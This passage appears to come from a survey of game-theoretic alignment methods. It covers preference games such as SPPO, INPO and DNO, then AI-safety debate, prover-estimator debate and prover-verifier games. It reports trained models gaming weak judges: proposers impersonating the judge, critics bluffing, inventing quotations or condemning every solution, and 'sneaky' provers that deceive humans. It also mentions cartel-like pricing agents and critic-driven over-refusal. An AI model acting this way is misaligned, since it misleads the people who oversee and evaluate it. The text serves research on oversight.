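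The training methods in this section would not account for the harm. Advantage Alignment would reward the shops for keeping prices high together, as would a utilitarian reward that counted only their profits. The contracts that worked best in CoopEval would amount to a cartel if they made a shop that cut prices compensate its rival. Adding the customers to the utilitarian sum removes the reward for collusion in the simple example, because the shops' extra \$100 comes from the customers. If the higher price also drives some customers away, the sum falls and the reward favours competition. But a shop that wants higher profits has little reason to train its pricing agent with a reward that includes customers.

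## What happens when models compete for human preference?

The people whose preferences a model learns from can also have conflicting interests. Most alignment training combines their preferences into one score per answer. In a *preference game*, two policies answer the same prompt, and each is trained to give the answer that people would choose over the other's. The policies are usually copies of one model, a form of self-play, but neither copy attacks the other.

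### Why one score may not fit

Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three answers to a question.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each answer therefore beats the next one two thirds of the time, even though each group's own ranking is consistent. Such preferences are called *cyclic*.

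No set of scores can reproduce them. Under the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO, an answer that wins two thirds of the time must lead by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 points. The scores would have to satisfy

$$r_A-r_B=0.69,\qquad r_B-r_C=0.69,\qquad r_C-r_A=0.69$$

The left-hand sides add up to zero and the right-hand sides to 2.07. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison.

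Now suppose the groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of users. A's fitted score is then slightly higher than the others, so a policy that maximised the score would always give A, even though 66% of users prefer C to A. Munos, Valko and colleagues use a similar example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) to argue that a policy should mix its answers when preferences are this evenly divided. A KL penalty reduces the problem. A's score is less than 0.03 points above C's, so with $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that gives each answer equally often, the trained policy would give A only about 38% of the time.

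### The preference game

Munos and colleagues replace the score with a preference model, $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$, which estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$. Averaging over prompts and answers gives $\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$, the rate at which policy $\pi$ beats policy $\pi'$. The goal is the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

$$\pi^*\in\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

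The two win rates add up to one, so subtracting one half from each makes the game zero-sum. With three equal groups, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C one third of the time each. Against a rival that always gives A, it wins $(1/2+1/3+2/3)/3=1/2$ of the time, and the same holds for B and C. A policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C.

The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any rival, whatever the preferences:

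1. Every policy wins exactly half the time against a copy of itself.
2. No policy can guarantee more than one half, because its rival could copy it. The best guaranteed win rate is therefore at most one half.
3. No rival can hold every policy below one half, because a policy could copy the rival. The lowest win rate that a rival can enforce is therefore at least one half.
4. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, these two values are equal, so both are exactly one half.
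5. The policy $\pi^*$ achieves the best guaranteed win rate, so $\mathcal{P}(\pi^*\succ\pi)\ge 1/2$ for every $\pi$.

In practice, both players also pay a KL penalty of strength $\tau$ for drifting from the reference model:

$$J(\pi,\pi')=\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]+\tau\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. But that policy is now guaranteed at least one half in $J$, which includes the penalties, so a rival can still beat it more than half the time. For example, if $\tau=0.01$ and the equilibrium policy has a divergence of 10 from the reference model, a rival with a divergence of 20 could win up to 60% of the time.

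The *duality gap* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium:

$$\mathrm{DualGap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi_1}J(\pi_1,\pi)-\min_{\pi_2}J(\pi,\pi_2)$$

The first term is the best result any rival can get against $\pi$, and the second is the worst result $\pi$ can get. Without the KL penalty, the policy that always gives A has a gap of $2/3-1/3=1/3$, and the equal mixture has a gap of zero. For a language model, calculating the gap exactly requires finding the best possible rival, so researchers usually compare a trained model with a few existing models.

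### Self-play preference optimisation, step by step

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) turns the game into a training method called SPPO. Each round has four steps.

1. The current model $\pi_t$ writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A preference model compares the answers with one another. An answer's average result, $\hat P$, estimates how often it would beat the current model.
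3. Training raises the probability of answers that win more than half the time and lowers the probability of those that win less.
4. The updated model becomes both player and opponent in the next round.

The third step minimises a squared error:

$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\big(\hat P-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 1, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons should become about 1.35 times as likely, and one that wins 20% should become 0.74 times as likely. The probability of an answer that wins half the time should stay the same.

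This loss approximates a classical rule for solving games, *multiplicative weights*, which multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_t))$ and then rescales. Wu and colleagues replace the hard-to-compute rescaling term with a constant, which produces the $\tfrac12$ in the loss.

SPPO also sets a separate target for each answer, whereas DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the winner and the loser. DPO's loss can therefore improve while the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls faster.

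Wu and colleagues prove that the duality gap of the average policy shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. The proof covers the average of all the models, not the last one. In the example with three equal groups, with exact updates and $\eta=1$, the policy would circle the equal mixture about once every 65 rounds and drift slowly away from it.

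### Making the last model converge

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, add a pull towards the reference model. In SPPO's notation, the update of their method, INPO, is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\tau}\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_t)\big)$$

Setting $\tau$ to zero gives SPPO's rule. INPO also avoids estimating win rates. It learns from pairs of the current model's own answers, each marked only with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, by minimising

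$$\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)}-(1-\eta\tau)\log\frac{\pi_t(y_w)}{\pi_t(y_l)}-\eta\tau\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{\eta}{2}\Big)^2$$

If A beats B in two thirds of their comparisons, the target for A over B is $+\eta/2$ two thirds of the time and $-\eta/2$ the rest, so its average is $\eta/6$. Averaged over all the answers the model might compare with A, these targets carry the same information as A's win rate.

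With the pull, the last model approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, as it does in Nash mirror descent. Munos and colleagues prove that the last model's KL divergence from the equilibrium in Nash mirror descent is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. With $\tau=0.1$ and $T=3$, this bound is 200, which is far too loose to show that a few rounds are enough.

Later research addresses other weaknesses:

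- **Drift.** *RSPO* (2025) warns that SPPO can move far from the reference model, where a small preference model may be wrong, and adds regularisation to prevent this.
- **The penalised target.** Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, prove that the last policy can converge to the original equilibrium, without a KL penalty. Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every possible answer some probability. At such an equilibrium every answer would win exactly half the time, including gibberish, so the condition is unrealistic for unrestricted text.
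- **Exploration.** A model learns only about answers it actually writes. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), the cost of learning can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, and deliberately seeking out unfamiliar answers can avoid this.
- **Close calls.** *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts the strength of each preference according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

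### Results against DPO

The 2024 scores are now mainly of historical interest. INPO won 42.6% of length-corrected comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 with a model based on Llama 3 8B. SimPO, a method related to DPO that doesn't use a game, reached 44.7% with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, so even then it was unclear whether using a game helped.

More recent evidence comes from Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, who independently rebuilt a method called direct Nash optimisation (DNO), using models and experiments from 2024. In theory, DNO fits the differences between answers' win rates. The practical version is simpler:

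1. The model writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o supplies a sixth.
2. GPT-4o scores all six from 0 to 6.
3. The program pairs high-scoring answers with clearly worse ones and adds some pairs from earlier rounds.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's win rate (%) against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4o as the judge. The last three rows come from separate runs with different settings.

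| Version | Win rate, length-corrected | Win rate, uncorrected | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.7 | 35.5 | 2,237 |
| DPO on fixed answers | 37.0 | 37.6 | 2,173 |
| DNO, one round | 39.0 | 43.0 | 3,281 |
| DNO, three rounds | 45.3 | 48.3 | 3,786 |
| DNO, separate run | 43.9 | 41.8 | 5,324 |
| DNO without GPT-4o's answers | 37.0 | 40.9 | 2,648 |
| DNO with GPT-4o's answer always winning | 35.2 | 42.0 | 3,207 |

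DNO beat DPO by 8.3 points, but this version of DPO learned from a fixed set of answers by older models. A fairer comparison would be with a well-tuned online DPO. Tsai and colleagues ran online DPO with little tuning, and it finished below the original model at 29.9%. They draw no conclusion from this. Tuning matters a great deal here, since switching between two learning rates changed win rates against an older GPT-4 model by 5 to 10 points.

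GPT-4o wrote the model answers, scored the training data and judged the test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. Each version had only one training run. Answers also became much longer. On Mistral 7B, DNO raised the length-corrected win rate from 6.8% to 18.4%, but the average answer grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

### The game or the fresh answers?

Practical DNO uses the DPO loss, so its advantage must come from the pairs it trains on. Removing GPT-4o's answers cut the length-corrected win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as DPO on fixed answers, although the uncorrected rate hardly changed. Much of the measured gain thus seems to come from a strong teacher's answers, which have nothing to do with an equilibrium. In runs that began with supervised training, leaving out old pairs also lowered the length-corrected rate, from 44.9% to 35.0%.

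Tsai and colleagues did not test whether repeatedly collecting fresh answers helps. They suggest testing this by training DPO only on the pairs from DNO's first round, with the same number of updates. They also cite 2025 research in which DPO-style training with answers refreshed every few updates did about as well as fully online training, and much better than training on fixed answers. That supports fresh data as an explanation. They also did not test cyclic preferences, the main reason for using a game.

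An older experiment by Munos and colleagues gives some support to the game. They trained models to summarise text, with each model learning from its own fresh summaries. Some models competed against the fixed starting model, and others against themselves. A separate language model preferred the self-play model's summaries to those of the fixed-opponent model 79% of the time.

This does not show that cycles were the reason. The self-play model also beat the starting model more often than the model trained to do so, 98.3% of the time compared with 94.3%. A more likely explanation is that a model learns little about which answers are best from an opponent that loses almost every comparison. An opponent that changes during training would help even if everyone agreed on one ranking. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately and do not claim that any of them is superior.

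### Competing with fixed human answers

SPIN, another self-play method from 2024, needs no preference judgements. It starts from a fixed set of prompts with human-written answers. In each round, the previous version of the model answers the same prompts. The new version then trains with a DPO-style loss on pairs of answers, always treating the human answer as the winner and the model's answer as the loser.

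The model therefore competes against its own earlier outputs, but its target, the human answers, stays fixed. Once its answers are indistinguishable from the human ones, it has nothing left to learn. Sun and colleagues describe SPIN as converging to the distribution of the human data, whereas SPPO and INPO are designed to find a policy that no rival beats. SPIN is useful when developers have good examples but no reliable judge.

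Its rule becomes harmful when the model writes a better answer than the example. Tsai and colleagues tested a similar rule that always marked GPT-4o's answer as the winner, and it lowered the length-corrected win rate by 8.7 points compared with letting the scores decide. In the third round of their main Llama run, the selected pairs included 7,602 in which the model's answer beat GPT-4o's and 6,057 in which it lost. The selection rule favoured the first kind by requiring a smaller lead, but always marking GPT-4o's answer as the winner would still have reversed many useful comparisons.

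### When one side moves first

Some methods treat preference training as a Stackelberg game between a leader, player 1, and a follower, player 2:

$$\pi_1^*\in\arg\max_{\pi_1}J_1\big(\pi_1,\pi_2^*(\pi_1)\big),\qquad \pi_2^*(\pi_1)\in\arg\max_{\pi_2}J_2(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

The game can also be played between a policy and a reward model. In STA-RLHF, one of the methods that Cai and colleagues review, the policy leads and the reward model follows. A fixed reward model becomes less accurate as the policy drifts. If the reward model will adapt instead, the policy gains less from exploiting its current errors. However, each policy update requires working out the reward model's response. SPAC keeps the same order but updates both models at the same pace, which makes it more practical for learning from a small, fixed set of comparisons. SGPO (2025) uses a Stackelberg game to handle scarce and noisy preferences,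 and its guarantees hold as long as the data do not shift too far.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats preference optimisation as a sequential game between a leader and a follower. In such games, the follower's success depends heavily on what it can see. In the example with three equal groups, a follower that knows only the leader's probabilities can do no better than tie if the leader mixes the answers equally. A follower that sees the leader's actual answer can always choose the one that beats it, and wins two thirds of the time. This is bad for the leader, but if the user receives the follower's answer, the second move works as a revision.

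### What a winning policy can still get wrong

A preference game compares two answers to the same prompt. Neither player chooses the prompt, so the game doesn't reward finding requests that would make the model cause harm. A harmful answer can also win. If 60% of raters prefer detailed instructions for something dangerous to any safer reply, the equilibrium policy without a KL penalty always gives the instructions. Tsai and colleagues measured neither attack success nor over-refusal, so their results don't show whether winning more comparisons made the model safer. AdvGame also trains its defender on comparisons, but it adds a safety criterion and an attacker.

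The equilibrium also protects minorities less than the three-group example suggests. In that example, it mixes answers only because no answer beats both of the others. If 51% of people prefer A to B and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium without a KL penalty gives A every time. The penalty would soften this by pulling the policy towards the reference model, but that model may not represent the minority either. If the two groups want different things, asking users what they want would serve both better than any single mixture of answers.

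Whoever supplies the preferences therefore has great influence. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes that the people who label answers may be unrepresentative or make mistakes when short of time. Groups may also misreport their preferences to pull the model their way, which Cai and colleagues model as a separate game. When a language model judges the answers, its preferences replace people's. Tsai and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 70B as the source of training scores, and the final length-corrected win rate fell from 45.3% to 40.1%. GPT-4o still judged the test, so they could not tell whether its training scores had been more accurate or had only matched its own preferences.

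## Does training models to argue help a judge?

A preference game works only if the judge can tell which answer is better. A person may not be able to tell when the answers are long proofs or large programs. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for such cases in *AI safety via debate*.

1. Two models read the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements.
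4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.

Each model tries to maximise its own chance of winning, so the game is zero-sum. The debate is used for training, and afterwards the model can stop at step 2 and give its answer. Other researchers hold debates only at answering time, to help a judge assess models not trained to debate. The two uses need different evidence, because untrained debaters haven't had a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

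### When honesty wins

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Let $w$ be the probability that an honest debater beats a dishonest one, and suppose that two debaters of the same kind each win half the time. A debater's chances of winning are then as follows.

| | Honest opponent | Dishonest opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Argue honestly** | $1/2$ | $w$ |
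| **Argue dishonestly** | $1-w$ | $1/2$ |

If $w$ is above one half, honesty is the better strategy against either opponent, so the only Nash equilibrium has two honest debaters. Lying becomes the better strategy against both if $w$ is 0.4, and the same training then teaches both models to lie. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to check, and whether people can judge debaters more persuasive than themselves.

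In theory, debate favors honesty because it can narrow a large dispute to one small enough for a judge to check. Suppose a model defends a calculation with 1,024 steps. It states the result at the halfway point, and its opponent says which half contains the error. After ten rounds, one step remains, and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Many of these problems probably take far too long to solve directly.

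### Flaws that nobody can find

Perfect play requires unlimited computing power, so a real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. A dishonest model can exploit this by splitting an easy question into many hard claims. If one claim in 100 is false and neither side knows which, an opponent that has to pick one has a 1% chance of picking the false one. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

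*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a protocol in which the honest side can win with limited computation. But as Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) explain in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, its debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every part works.

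Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the method of narrowing a debate to smaller claims, but change who has to find the flaw. A *prover* splits its claim into smaller ones, and an *estimator* gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability that it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover can't find a wrong probability, the estimator wins. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a flaw so well that neither side can find it.

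They prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. For example, an argument that needs 100 independent claims to be true is 90% likely to hold if each claim is 99.9% likely, but only 37% likely if each is 99% likely. The protocol may reject an unstable argument even when it is correct, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. A July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability. The theorem still assumes that humans judge the final small claims correctly, and it describes an equilibrium that training may not reach.

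Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to play this game on questions about long passages. The estimator learned from the squared error of its probabilities, and the prover learned with GRPO. Neither clearly improved. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover barely changed during training. The prover's smaller claims were often barely related to the original claim.

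Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives and gradient-based training are structurally mismatched, but their experiment can't establish that. The prover received only 20 updates in 100 iterations, and the models that checked the final claims were unreliable. The result shows that small models can fail to learn the game at all, which leaves the theorem's prediction about trained players untested.

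### Help at answering time

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how well a weaker model judges a stronger model's answers, without training either model. In the baseline, *consultancy*, the stronger model defends its own answer. In the paper's version of debate, a second copy of the stronger model also reads the answer and agrees or disagrees with it. The table shows how much debate changed the judge's F1 score, averaged over correct and incorrect answers.

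| Debater | Judge | Task | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | Qwen3.5 35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairs, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the last two, the critic recognised errors no better than the judge did, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both problems before relying on debate, though they found this pattern in only five pairs. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Their critic is free to agree, so it has less incentive to mislead the judge than a critic in a zero-sum game. A simpler prompt halved the first pair's gain, to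 7.3 points.

### Early training experiments

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt at debate training, which did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had more success with a variant of DPO. Their debaters read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story, but the debaters could show the judge verified quotations.

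Judge accuracy rose as the debaters became more skilled, but the researchers saw no such rise in consultancy. This supports the idea that opposition makes persuasive skill more useful to a judge. But part of the benefit may come from quotations from text the judge couldn't read. The training program also assigned each debater an answer, which was wrong half the time, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to choose true answers.

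### Slowing the exploitation of a weak judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose its own answer. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. One copy of the model, the *proposer*, solves a problem, and another, the *critic*, writes a short critique. The judge then gives eight independent verdicts. If six accept the solution, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The team used the correct answers only to measure progress.

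They tracked how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=(a-b)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}}$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct solutions that the judge accepts, $b$ is the share of incorrect solutions that it accepts, $p$ is the share of all solutions that are correct, and $q$ is the share of all solutions that the judge accepts. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of the correct ones and 10 of the incorrect ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. If the proposer learns to sound convincing and the judge accepts all 70 correct solutions and 28 of the 30 incorrect ones, the average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.98 while the coefficient falls to 0.22.

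When the proposer trained without a critic, its reward rose as its accuracy fell. Partway through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. With a critic, this behaviour did not appear, and the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers.

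The difference in peaks is small, and Kenton and colleagues caution that their statistics overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent. The results after the peak matter more. Without correct answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall, so a method whose accuracy holds steady is valuable. But the debate runs used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer. Slower learning alone would delay exploitation of the judge. A baseline with the same reduced learning rate would show how much of the delay comes from the critic. Matches between earlier and later versions suggest that both debaters had largely stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, so slower learning probably doesn't fully explain the delay.

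Asking the judge to compare two solutions made the problem worse, because the proposer learned to exploit the judge even faster. Paired comparisons had made the defender safer in AdvGame, the attacker-defender method, so their value seems to depend on the task and the judge.

### When the critic fools the judge

A critic can exploit the judge too. In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, critiques grew longer until the critic won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left less room to explain a subtle error. One version of the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic learned to ignore this instruction because it gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution.

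They also tested whether a critic that can identify the correct verdict can also convince the judge of it. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for correct classifications, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. An honest debater may therefore lose even when it has found the error, and in that case $w$ could fall below one half.

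A rebuttal from the proposer helped when the judge was very weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The critic then invented quotations and bluffed, and the judge often believed it. The proposer used its rebuttal partly to accuse the critic in capital letters, but adding the rebuttal still made the judge more reliable and brought the proposer's accuracy close to its level with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

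Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) saw the critic win more completely in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. In longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer and then attacked in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising.

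Both can happen because the training algorithm compares solutions to the same problem. Suppose half of a group of solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 10% of the correct ones and 2% of the incorrect ones. The average reward is 0.06, so the average advantage is +0.04 for correct solutions and −0.04 for incorrect ones. If the judge accepted 90% and 30%, the advantages would be +0.30 and −0.30. The unfair critic therefore weakens the training signal but doesn't reverse it. Wells and colleagues present their results, which come from one random seed, as an illustration.

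### Does the critic need to learn?

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, approximated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. If one draws $n$ times from a pool of $N$ solutions and keeps the highest-scoring draw, the solution ranked $k$ from the bottom is chosen with probability

$$P(k)=\Big(\frac{k}{N}\Big)^n-\Big(\frac{k-1}{N}\Big)^n$$

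With 50 solutions and ten draws, the judge's favourite has an 18% chance of being selected, compared with 2% for a single draw. Raising the number of draws, $n$, imitates stronger training, and the same method can strengthen the critic separately.

Gould and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 28 programming, proof and logic questions. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy, but adding an unoptimised critic reversed this. Optimising the critic as well made no measurable difference.

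Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train both the proposer and the critic, because in their early experiments a frozen critic did no better than no critic. A difference between the experiments could explain this. Reinforcement learning, unlike selecting from a fixed pool, can teach a proposer a trick that works across thousands of problems, and a critic may need to learn to expose it. But Kenton and colleagues give few details of their frozen-critic test, and Gould and colleagues' estimates are too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

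### Making solutions easier to check

Another approach trains the judge as well. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, wanted solutions whose reasoning people can follow, a property they call *legibility*. Their game has three roles. A small *verifier* learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A *helpful* prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a *sneaky* prover learns to write incorrect ones that it also accepts. If $c$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and $v$ is the verifier's estimated probability that it is correct, a simplified version of the rewards is

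$$R_{\mathrm{helpful}}=c\,v,\qquad R_{\mathrm{sneaky}}=(1-c)\,v,\qquad R_{\mathrm{verifier}}=c\log v+(1-c)\log(1-v)$$

The game can only be trained on problems where someone knows which solutions are correct, whereas debate is meant for questions where nobody knows. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, which is evidence that making solutions legible to a small model can make them more legible to humans too. But people got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training also produces a model that is better at deceiving them.

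Rewarding legibility can reduce accuracy. Suppose one method solves 95% of problems correctly, but the verifier accepts only 60% of its correct solutions. A simpler method solves 85% correctly, and the verifier accepts 90% of those solutions. The helpful prover's average reward is 0.57 with the first method and 0.77 with the second, so training favors the second even though it is ten percentage points less accurate.

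*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this trade-off by leaving the solver fixed and training a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so they are easier to check. In the game's equilibria, the translator is faithful to the original solution. In early experiments, solutions became easier to follow without losing accuracy, but no human study has measured the improvement.

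### Two other critic games

SPC (self-play critic) trains a critic to find mistakes in individual steps of reasoning. A generator plants an error in a step and the critic tries to spot it, and each wins when the other loses. The generator could win by making a harmless change instead of a real error, so the game needs a check that the altered step is wrong. Planted errors may differ from the ones models make by accident.

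Peer elicitation rewards truthful reports by comparing what different models report, without needing the correct answers. Rewarding agreement alone would fail, because two models could always say "correct". One solution is to subtract the rate at which they agree on unrelated questions. Suppose half the answers are correct, and two models each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of shared questions and 50% of unrelated ones, so honest reports earn 0.18. Always saying "correct" earns $1-1=0$. But if both models approve whichever half of the answers is longer, they earn $1-0.5=0.5$. Honest reports therefore earn the most only when the models have no easier pattern to agree on.

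### Better reasoning or better alignment?

Most of these results concern mathematics, programming, logic and reading. Kenton and colleagues came closest to testing alignment when they instructed the proposer to give wrong answers. Debate training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. With the normal judge, accuracy also recovered without a critic, so the result shows only that rewards can override a prompt. They left for later work the question of whether debate can expose a model that has learned to deceive.

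None of the training experiments measured attack success or over-refusal. A debate about whether to answer a sensitive request would lack the fixed correct answer that a mathematics problem has, and two honest debaters could disagree. If the critic always received more reward for persuading the judge that a reply was unsafe, it might argue against harmless answers, as Wells and colleagues' critic argued against correct solutions, and the model would learn to refuse too much.
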